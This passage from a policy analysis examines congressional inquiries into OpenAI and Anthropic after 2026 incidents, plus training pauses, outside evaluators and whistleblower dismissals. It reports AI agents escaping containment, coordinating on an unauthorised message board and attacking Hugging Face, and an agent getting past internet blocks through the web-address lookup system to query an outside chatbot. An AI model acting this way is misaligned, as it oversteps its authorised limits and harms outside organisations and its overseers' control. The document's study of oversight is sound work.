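OpenAI's main defence was that it had investigated the incident and published what it found. This defence has some merit, because OpenAI made a good deal of embarrassing information public without a subpoena. By Casar's own account, the reports revealed that the attack was far larger than OpenAI had first suggested, that agents had first got past its internet boundary on 26 May, and that its security systems had flagged suspicious activity twice before the attack, though evaluations continued each time.

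There are also good reasons not to publish raw logs, which could contain attack methods that still work, other companies' data or details of how OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI withheld some details from the outside review to protect its intellectual property. But these reasons apply mainly to the public release that Casar and Matsui wanted. They are much weaker objections to letting committee staff read the logs in private, especially since OpenAI had already shown outside researchers more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The members might have learned more by asking for the same access as those researchers.

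A week after its reply, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was still analysing the incidents in depth. It had also promised to work with METR on an independent review. The unfinished investigation would be a fair reason to postpone conclusions about why the models behaved as they did, but it does not explain why Anthropic left out its existing rules on when staff must report an incident to executives or the government, which Casar had also requested.

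Casar also used OpenAI's disclosures to press Anthropic. OpenAI had held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, so he asked whether Anthropic would hold comparable runs until METR had finished. He also asked Anthropic for a report as thorough as OpenAI's and a publication date. Anthropic would find it hard to call such a report impossible when its main competitor had just produced one.

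### Six days inside OpenAI

Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which gave legislators their first outside account of the incident.

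The reviewers received about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and took part anyway. The three reviewers could not read all of this in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR itself describes as "often-unreliable".

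OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The reviewers did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's internal investigation and planned fixes. They could therefore describe what the agents did during the attack but say little about how OpenAI's managers had handled the warning signs.

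Under the terms of the review, METR could describe the review's scope and conditions, but OpenAI could remove any other nonpublic information. For example, OpenAI allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from the redactions noted in the text.

Legislators shouldn't treat METR's review as a fully independent audit. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate. METR also says its reviewers knew that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing the problem.

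METR thinks a thorough investigation would require much more access, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Researchers would need to run every model involved, reconstruct the incident from complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The August review fell well short of this standard, although METR praised OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more data on request.

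Congress probably did not cause the review. The researchers arrived at OpenAI on the evening of 29 July, two days before Ogles and Ramirez sent their letter and twelve days before Casar and Matsui sent theirs. OpenAI may have expected questions from Congress, but it also had to reassure customers, investors and its own staff. The researchers' last visit, on 15 and 16 August, when they received a more complete set of transcripts, did come after the letters. But METR attributes that visit to gaps in the data that its second private report had pointed out.

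### How senators used the review

On 9 September, Hawley opened an investigation as chair of the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management. Solender and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop* that he asked OpenAI 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October. Because he wrote as a subcommittee chair, his questions were a committee request, unlike the letters from Casar and Matsui.

Hawley's request was also broader than Casar and Matsui's. In a six-page letter, he demanded internal policies, training materials, source code, logs, communications and incident records, according to MeriTalk. He wanted a complete timeline with timestamps and an explanation of why OpenAI had continued its evaluations after the first signs of trouble. He also asked about every such incident since the company was founded, according to the magazine Mother Jones, while Casar and Matsui had asked for a count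 covering one year.

Hawley cited METR's findings on how many agents had taken part and how they had coordinated. The reviewers could not query the internal model that, by his account, was involved in 95% of the agents' attack activity. CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* quotes his complaint that they had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed it. He asked OpenAI to explain these restrictions and hand over its agreements with the reviewers.

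Hawley's most serious accusation was that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and recklessly let the tests continue. Mother Jones attributes the evidence for this to the METR and Redwood review, but that review did not determine when OpenAI learned of the behaviour. Solender and Curi link Hawley's investigation to OpenAI's own report, which is the more likely source of the evidence.

Blumenthal sent seven questions on the same day as Hawley's letter, with answers due on 24 September. He asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood any information and why it had provided data for such a short period (Office of Sen. Blumenthal, 2026). He relied on a New York Times report that the reviewers had received only one week of data. That figure was slightly misleading, because OpenAI's official limits covered 18 days, but nearly all the transcripts did come from the final week.

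Blumenthal also cited evidence from outside the review. Other researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. He asked when OpenAI had learned of these posts and why it had not disclosed them. Citing an OpenAI employee who told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while", he also asked for a list of every case in which agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation. OpenAI had not answered a similar question from Casar about numbers.

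Blumenthal's last question was about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the board body that can delay a release. He asked when the committee had learned of the breaches, what part it had played in the investigation, and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations. None of the House letters included these questions. A full answer would show whether the directors responsible for safety had a chance to intervene before the attack or learned of the problem only afterwards.

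On 10 September, Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, instead called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess the safety and risks of its models. This could work better than another list of questions, because agencies have more technical staff than a senator's office and can examine sensitive material without publishing it. But Van Hollen could not compel OpenAI to cooperate with them.

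OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans responded to the senators' inquiries in the press, calling the incident a warning about increasingly capable AI and saying OpenAI had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report". This reply was much the same as the one OpenAI had given Casar, and did not address the senators' complaint that the report and the review left things out. It is unclear whether OpenAI later sent Hawley or Blumenthal a fuller reply, or whether either company gave Casar the answers he wanted by 15 September. By late October, Casar was among twenty House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI again, this time mainly about its treatment of whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

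### Anthropic's redactions in November

On 5 November, METR published another report, this one on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The report illustrates how much a company can withhold from an outside review. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, which was separate from its work on the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

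According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In August, by contrast, METR said that OpenAI's redactions left out little important information that was not flagged in the text.

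Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious argument against publication, but it is less convincing as a reason not to show the evidence to a committee in confidence.

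METR had secured the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. A committee could use this table as a list of documents to request. Without the documents, legislators can only decide how much to trust METR's judgement.

### Were the inquiries a token gesture?

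Mother Jones dismissed Hawley's investigation as a "mild concession" to growing opposition to the AI industry. It doubted that OpenAI would comply, because the company's reply to Casar had been late and incomplete. Those doubts are reasonable, although the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The magazine was too generous in saying that OpenAI had eventually provided some of the logs, since Casar and Reuters both reported that the company had sent none.

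Most of the important facts, including the scale of the attack, the early warnings and the posts on the German website, came from OpenAI's own report, METR's review, journalists and independent researchers rather than from the inquiries. Legislators then quoted these findings back to OpenAI. If Casar and Matsui had never written, the public would probably know almost as much about what the agents did.

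But the letters did show which facts were missing. Before August, a reader of OpenAI's disclosures might not have noticed that the company had never said how it classified the models or how often similar events had occurred. Casar's follow-up made these omissions easy to see, and regulators, attorneys general and other committees can now ask about them directly. They can also use OpenAI's footnote about events in May and June, in which the company acknowledged that there was more to investigate.

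The exchange with Anthropic may have had a more direct effect. The members had asked whether the company could support its claim about the models' beliefs with anything besides the models' written reasoning. Two weeks later, Anthropic described follow-up experiments that included resampling (running a model repeatedly from the same point to see how often it behaves the same way) and tests of what the model believed. It also told them that its model Mythos 5 had correctly recognised that its planned action would be a real attack if its environment were real, and had then "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

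The experiments pass the check on specificity because they addressed the question the members had asked. The timing is less certain, since Anthropic may have planned or begun them before 10 August. Its researchers also had their own reasons to find out why the models had behaved this way. Casar complained that the company had said very little about the results, so the members learned that Anthropic was testing its explanation but not whether the tests supported it.

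Hawley's investigation could reveal more than the earlier letters did if OpenAI gave him the internal communications he requested. Those might show who knew about the agents' behaviour in May and June, what they advised, and who decided to let the evaluations continue.

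## Did legislative pressure reach decisions on training and release?

While members of Congress waited for answers about the 2026 incidents, OpenAI paused training twice and held back a model it had planned to release in October, and Anthropic halted some tests and training. These decisions were a much bigger sacrifice than adding a contract term or a parental control, so they matter most in judging what the inquiries achieved. The table lists them alongside what legislators were doing at the time.

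| Date (2026) | Company decisions | Legislative acts |
|---|---|---|
| July, after the Hugging Face incident | OpenAI pauses research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | |
| Late July | | Senator Mark Warner arranges to meet Altman; two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 31 July | | Ogles and Ramirez ask OpenAI for a briefing, with no deadline |
| Probably by 4 August | OpenAI begins a two-week pause in some training | |
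| 7 August | OpenAI concludes that its model Astra may have critical cyber capabilities, and monitors it more closely | |
| 10 August | | House members write to OpenAI and Anthropic, with a deadline of 24 August |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces the two-week pause and says its largest run is on hold | |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest run | |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports that it halted external cyber evaluations and paused some training environments | |
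| 2 September | | Casar calls both companies' replies insufficient |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | |
| 9 September | | Hawley opens an investigation; Blumenthal writes to OpenAI |
| 12 September | Altman promises to admit outside evaluators | |
| 20 September | OpenAI stops a run after an agent reaches the internet, then pauses other frontier training | |
| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | |
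| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training | Hawley's deadline |
| 23 October | OpenAI announces that it has resumed | |
| 29 October | OpenAI announces wider monitoring | Twenty House Democrats ask it to keep the pause |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces agreements with four evaluators | |

### The pauses of July and August

OpenAI's first halt probably came before any formal request from Congress. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, that it had paused the riskiest research runs immediately after the Hugging Face incident, then reviewed them one by one and let some resume under new controls. It had disclosed the incident on 21 July, ten days before Ogles and Ramirez asked for a briefing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* that Warner, the senior Democrat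 on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was due to see Altman in the last week of July. Warner's office would not say what was on the agenda.

The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks well) on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI described it in the past tense on 18 August. If the pause was over by then, it began no later than 4 August, so the House letters of 10 August came too late to cause it. The request for a briefing may have come in time, but OpenAI did not need to pause training to give one.

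OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" cyber level in its Preparedness Framework. It did not mention Congress. OpenAI (2026) had also disclosed on 4 August that models had gone beyond their intended boundaries in tests at two outside firms. The company therefore had enough reason to slow down without pressure from Congress.

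OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered, and the company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. The company restarted it on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. That was four days after the House members' deadline and three days before OpenAI replied to them. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The day before the release, Casar had told OpenAI that its answers were insufficient. OpenAI evidently did not think it had to satisfy the members before it trained or released a model.

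On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It is unclear whether the halt began before or after the House letter. Either way, Anthropic had a strong reason to act, because its models had hacked three organisations during such evaluations.

### The pause after 20 September

Congress is more likely to have influenced OpenAI's second pause. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in training could not solve a search task with the offline copy of the web it had been given. The agent found that the system for looking up web addresses could still reach the public internet, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. After the chatbot answered a test question about the capital of France, the agent sent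 18 more questions.

OpenAI stopped that run and said it would not resume training that model. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the gap was closed and attacked its own defences to look for other gaps.

OpenAI had been much less cautious in July, when it resumed its cyber evaluations three days after its agents crashed an internal server. In September it stopped training for 11 days over an agent that seems to have done far less damage. Between the two incidents, Hawley accused the company of recklessly letting tests continue. Anyone at OpenAI who wanted to continue training after 20 September would again have had to defend carrying on after an incident. An inquiry could well help those arguing for more caution.

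But OpenAI had also seen what could happen when a warning was ignored. Its safety case, the written argument that a training run is safe enough to proceed, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The agent had just disproved that assumption, and OpenAI gave this as its reason for pausing. Continuing would have been hard to justify even if Hawley had never written.

The incident also tested OpenAI's August promise to pause an activity unless staff could dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. On 20 September the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule covered the alert, the rule failed within five weeks of its announcement.

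### When did training resume?

Reports from late October conflict over whether OpenAI's training pause was still in force. Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October believing that it was, and asked him to keep it until independent oversight was in place (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). But OpenAI had said on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*). The company's statement, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, covered both reinforcement learning and the internal use of frontier models.

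The members were therefore asking OpenAI to extend a pause that had ended four weeks earlier. OpenAI did not announce the restart until three weeks after it happened, and the members may have drafted their letter before then. OpenAI resumed training on the day its answers to Hawley were due, and it is unclear whether the company told him.

Some restrictions outlasted the pause. OpenAI cut frontier models off from the live internet during training and gave them a stored copy of the web instead, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). It had kept a few connections for purposes such as logging, but its own agents found weaknesses in almost all of them when it had the agents attack them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company intends to keep the internet blocked until it considers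 its safeguards adequate. The House letters had asked how OpenAI would prevent another escape, and the block is a more lasting answer than an 11-day pause.

The monitoring OpenAI described on 29 October also matches what legislators had asked about. Ogles and Ramirez had worried that the company failed to notice its agents in real time. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system now covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, as well as all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In a simulation of the July incident, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' first escape, more than 30 hours before the real agents breached Hugging Face.

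However, OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring during a review by METR and Redwood Research that began on 21 July, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The October letter also cites a New York Times report that two employees warned executives months before the breach about poor monitoring of the newest models. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Since OpenAI had already heard this advice and put its release schedule first, the breach is the most obvious reason it later accepted the delay.

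### The release that OpenAI held back

According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope of what it was authorised to do. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards".

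The delay had lasted at least seven weeks by then and probably cost OpenAI substantial revenue. But members of Congress had written about agents that escaped during tests, and they do not seem to have asked about this model. The test results are enough to explain the delay, because after a summer of such incidents, releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have been a serious legal and commercial risk. It is unclear whether the board's Safety and Security Committee asked for the delay or only learned of it.

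### Pressure from outside Congress

In September the labs also faced pressure from their competitors and staff. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to coordinate its pace. Altman publicly agreed, and employees published an open letter on pacing. Amodei's essay came too late to explain the August pauses, but it may have made the September pause easier, because a lab that stops may lose less ground if its main rival has said that everyone should slow down.

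The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. If the companies knew about it from the start, it could have influenced every decision in the table. Unlike the House Democrats, the agency can demand documents and sue.

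The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a weaker explanation for the pauses because President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September, after OpenAI had stopped training and shelved its model. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is more relevant to OpenAI's next decision, to let outside evaluators into the company.

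### Who the evaluators are

Amodei had promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access to some of its internal models, data and staff. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day and spoke of "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on the terms of these agreements as reported by Mother Jones, Boise State Public Radio and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi.

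| Evaluator | What it examines | Time | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Agreed models, data and periods; staff whom OpenAI approves | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | Saved versions of the model, training records and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
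| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, tests and results; approved researchers | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Unclear | "Deep access", which OpenAI has not defined | Some findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

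Apollo's terms are the clearest. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can examine relevant code, training results and the models' available reasoning, and question versions of a model saved partway through training. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it would look bad.

Apollo can publish conclusions that OpenAI dislikes and explain how redactions affect them. But it cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi reports that Apollo can disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

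These publication rights are better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. In the monitoring review that METR and Redwood conducted from 21 July to 11 August, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. The reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Readers of Apollo's reports should at least be able to see where evidence is missing, so a committee would know what to request.

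The evaluators also differ in independence. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its assessments. Goodfire's assignment looks more like ordinary contract work, since it will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

### Is this "employee-like access"?

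The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the outside evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. This is a serious restriction because an outsider may not know which problem to look for until an employee mentions it.

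METR's assignment is also narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour it had proposed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view from October that evaluators should ideally have access comparable to an employee's when studying similar questions.

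OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It also said assessors can ask to meet staff who are not on the list. AI companies have a legitimate worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors, but that worry already applied on 12 September, when Altman made his promise without mentioning narrower terms. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. He is in dispute with OpenAI, though the published terms support what he says about access.

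The four evaluators may learn a lot about how the models behave, but thezvi points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This is the most important gap for legislators, and the House members had asked about it in August.

Outside evaluation was not Congress's idea either. OpenAI had set out its approach a year earlier in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Several labs had already shown METR their most capable internal models in early 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The October letter from House Democrats set a deadline of 13 November, three days before the announcement. But OpenAI had said by 25 October that new outside partnerships were coming, according to ITHome, citing the Wall Street Journal.

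OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California's attorney general sued the company that week over what he called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. His office already had some leverage over OpenAI through the restructuring agreements. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions by the company in those agreements.

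Legislators had a more concrete influence in Illinois. A law signed there on 6 July will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries from January 2028 (MINT Lab, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). The audits would cover the question the four evaluators leave out. The law also gives OpenAI a reason to start early, since it will have to admit auditors anyway.

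### The decisions on the five checks

| Decision | Timing | Specificity | Cost | Persistence | Rival causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI halts risky runs, July | Probably fails | Passes, though the questions came later | High | Partly: many runs resumed under new controls | Fails: the incident is enough |
| OpenAI's two-week pause | Probably fails | Partly | High | Temporary by design | Fails: the incident and Astra's cyber abilities |
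| OpenAI holds its largest run | Unclear | Partly | High | Ended before OpenAI answered the House | Fails: the same |
| Anthropic's halt | Unclear | Passes | Moderate | Temporary | Fails: its own review had found the hacks |
| OpenAI's September pause | Passes | Passes: Hawley had objected to tests that continued | High | Lasted 11 days | Unclear: the new escape may be enough |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Passes | Fails | High | Passes so far | Fails: internal test results |
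| OpenAI widens its monitoring | Unclear: work began by July or early August | Passes | High | Passes so far | Fails: the incident is enough |
| OpenAI admits evaluators | Passes for the August and September letters | Partly: nobody checks compliance | Moderate | Too early to tell | Fails: Amodei's promise and the accord |

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have named Congress as a reason for any of these decisions. That is weak evidence that Congress had no influence, because a company may prefer to present a pause as its own idea. But OpenAI has credited other outside influences, naming the White House accord in November and two attorneys general when it launched parental controls in 2025.

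### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

Some months before these incidents, on 24 February 2026, a new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. It removed the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

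A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful lab stops while its rivals continue, less careful companies may end up with the most capable models. But the new condition also makes the commitment weakest when competition is closest, which is when a lab is most tempted to skimp on safety.

It is unclear whether any legislator asked Anthropic about the revision. The House members asked in August about the hacking incidents. Casar's follow-up in September raised the possibility of a single pause, but not the rule for deciding on one. A rule like this is a good subject for a letter because the useful questions are short and hard to evade: how large a lead counts as significant, who measures it, and whether Anthropic had such a lead on the day it changed the policy.

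## Do inquiries protect employees who raise safety concerns?

Legislators rely on lab employees to learn which safety problems to ask about. All three letters to OpenAI in 2024 cited a newspaper article that grew out of employees' complaints and described rushed testing. Employees can lose a great deal by speaking up, so they are more likely to do it if they expect protection. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026).

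Most insiders who testify in public have already left their labs. Helen Toner and William Saunders no longer worked with OpenAI when they appeared before senators in 2024, and Jacob Coxon testified about the dangers of AI after resigning from Anthropic. Former employees have no job at the lab to lose, but their knowledge soon goes out of date. Congress needs to hear from current staff to learn what tests a lab is running now, but they take a greater risk by testifying.

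### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. One of the newspaper's reporters then named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during its review of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

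OpenAI gave its fullest explanation in a 9 October statement, which Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found more than they admitted in their own account. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns, and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising them.

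In a post reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him in person that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He says the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

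More detail emerged later in October in a Wall Street Journal account, summarised by the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. It centres on Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, whom METR had brought in to speed up its analysis of the agents' logs. In early September, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new architecture that made its reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI reportedly believes that Greenblatt was the source for that report and that he got his information from the researchers. It reportedly dismissed Korbak and Balesni for exchanging disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly found the disappearing-message setting when it checked the researchers' personal phones.

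Greenblatt says that the two men gave him no sensitive information and that he passed none to The Information. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues also deny being the source. They say the article damaged their efforts to get several companies to agree on limits for such architectures.

The allegation against Wang is different, though some reports don't distinguish the three cases. By her account, an executive gave her access to their email so that she could help with recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes OpenAI's first statement,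 which accused the three of breaking rules on "accessing and handling" information. The word "accessing" may refer to Wang's case.

If Wang's account is complete, OpenAI dismissed her for a mistake that its IT department had made likely. But the company says it is "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, so it presumably disputes part of her account or knows something she left out, though it has not said which.

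Much of the dispute over Korbak and Balesni depends on whether the rules were clear at the time. OpenAI says they were. The researchers reply that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still writing its internal policies during it. They also say that Balesni discussed his work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details before he shared anything. Dated copies of the policies would help settle much of the question of whether the rules were clear. The messages may not help, because if they have disappeared, neither side can show whether they contained secrets.

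Korbak believes OpenAI's real motive was to punish him for months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. A general purge of critics is less likely, because by the researchers' own count 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on slowing AI development, and there is no sign that the company dismissed anyone for signing. But a company might tolerate a petition and still object to staff who talk closely with outside auditors, since the auditors can publish what they find.

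Outsiders could not resolve an earlier dispute of this kind either. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

Colleagues may draw the same lesson whoever is right, because they saw two people who had worked with outside investigators lose their jobs and they can't see the evidence. The researchers argue in their letter that if conduct that was normal a month earlier can now end a career, nobody at OpenAI knows what is allowed. This fear is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the three researchers, and no survey of OpenAI's staff appears to have measured it.

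### What twenty House members asked for

Greg Casar promised on 1 October to send OpenAI "a demand for transparency". The demand came in the 29 October letter from twenty House Democrats, which also dealt with the training pause. It contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. The members asked what information the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered this grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

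OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a fair reason to stay silent when a former employee also wants privacy, but Balesni has publicly invited the company to send him its concerns in writing. OpenAI could at least give the three former employees its reasons and let them decide whether to show those reasons to Congress.

The members also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. This went further than OpenAI's earlier statement that it does not dismiss people for "raising concerns". An engineer can raise a concern without revealing anything confidential, but outsiders usually need some confidential detail to judge whether it is serious. A promise that left OpenAI's confidentiality rules unchanged would not have helped Korbak or Balesni. OpenAI would need to specify which outsiders employees may talk to and what they may tell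 them. It would help even more if OpenAI also agreed to give written reasons before a dismissal and let the board's Safety and Security Committee review them.

In August, the members had asked OpenAI whether anyone had given an early warning about monitoring. Constantin reports that the company's reply of 31 August did not mention the two employees whose warnings the New York Times had reported, an omission the members pointed out in the letter. Insiders' knowledge therefore let legislators check an answer as well as frame a question.

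But the members learned of the warnings from a newspaper, which presumably got its information from people in or close to the company. Congress may therefore have caught the omission only because someone took the risk of breaking OpenAI's rule against leaks to the media.

OpenAI does not seem to have publicly answered the October letter or changed its policy on raising concerns in response. It set out some rules for contact with outsiders on 16 November, when it announced its four evaluators. The researchers had asked for clear rules, and these are clearer than what they describe from the summer. The rules are also restrictive, for example in limiting Apollo's conversations with staff. The October letter probably did not lead to these rules, because OpenAI had said on 9 October that it was already finalising the contracts.

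### What the law protects in December 2026

No single federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face incident and warned a government body. Their reason is that most statutes cover reports of illegal conduct, and the danger might not have been illegal.

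California's SB 53 comes closest to filling this gap. It forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for certain disclosures or using contracts to prevent those disclosures. The statute covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson who sees an alarming test result is not protected. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

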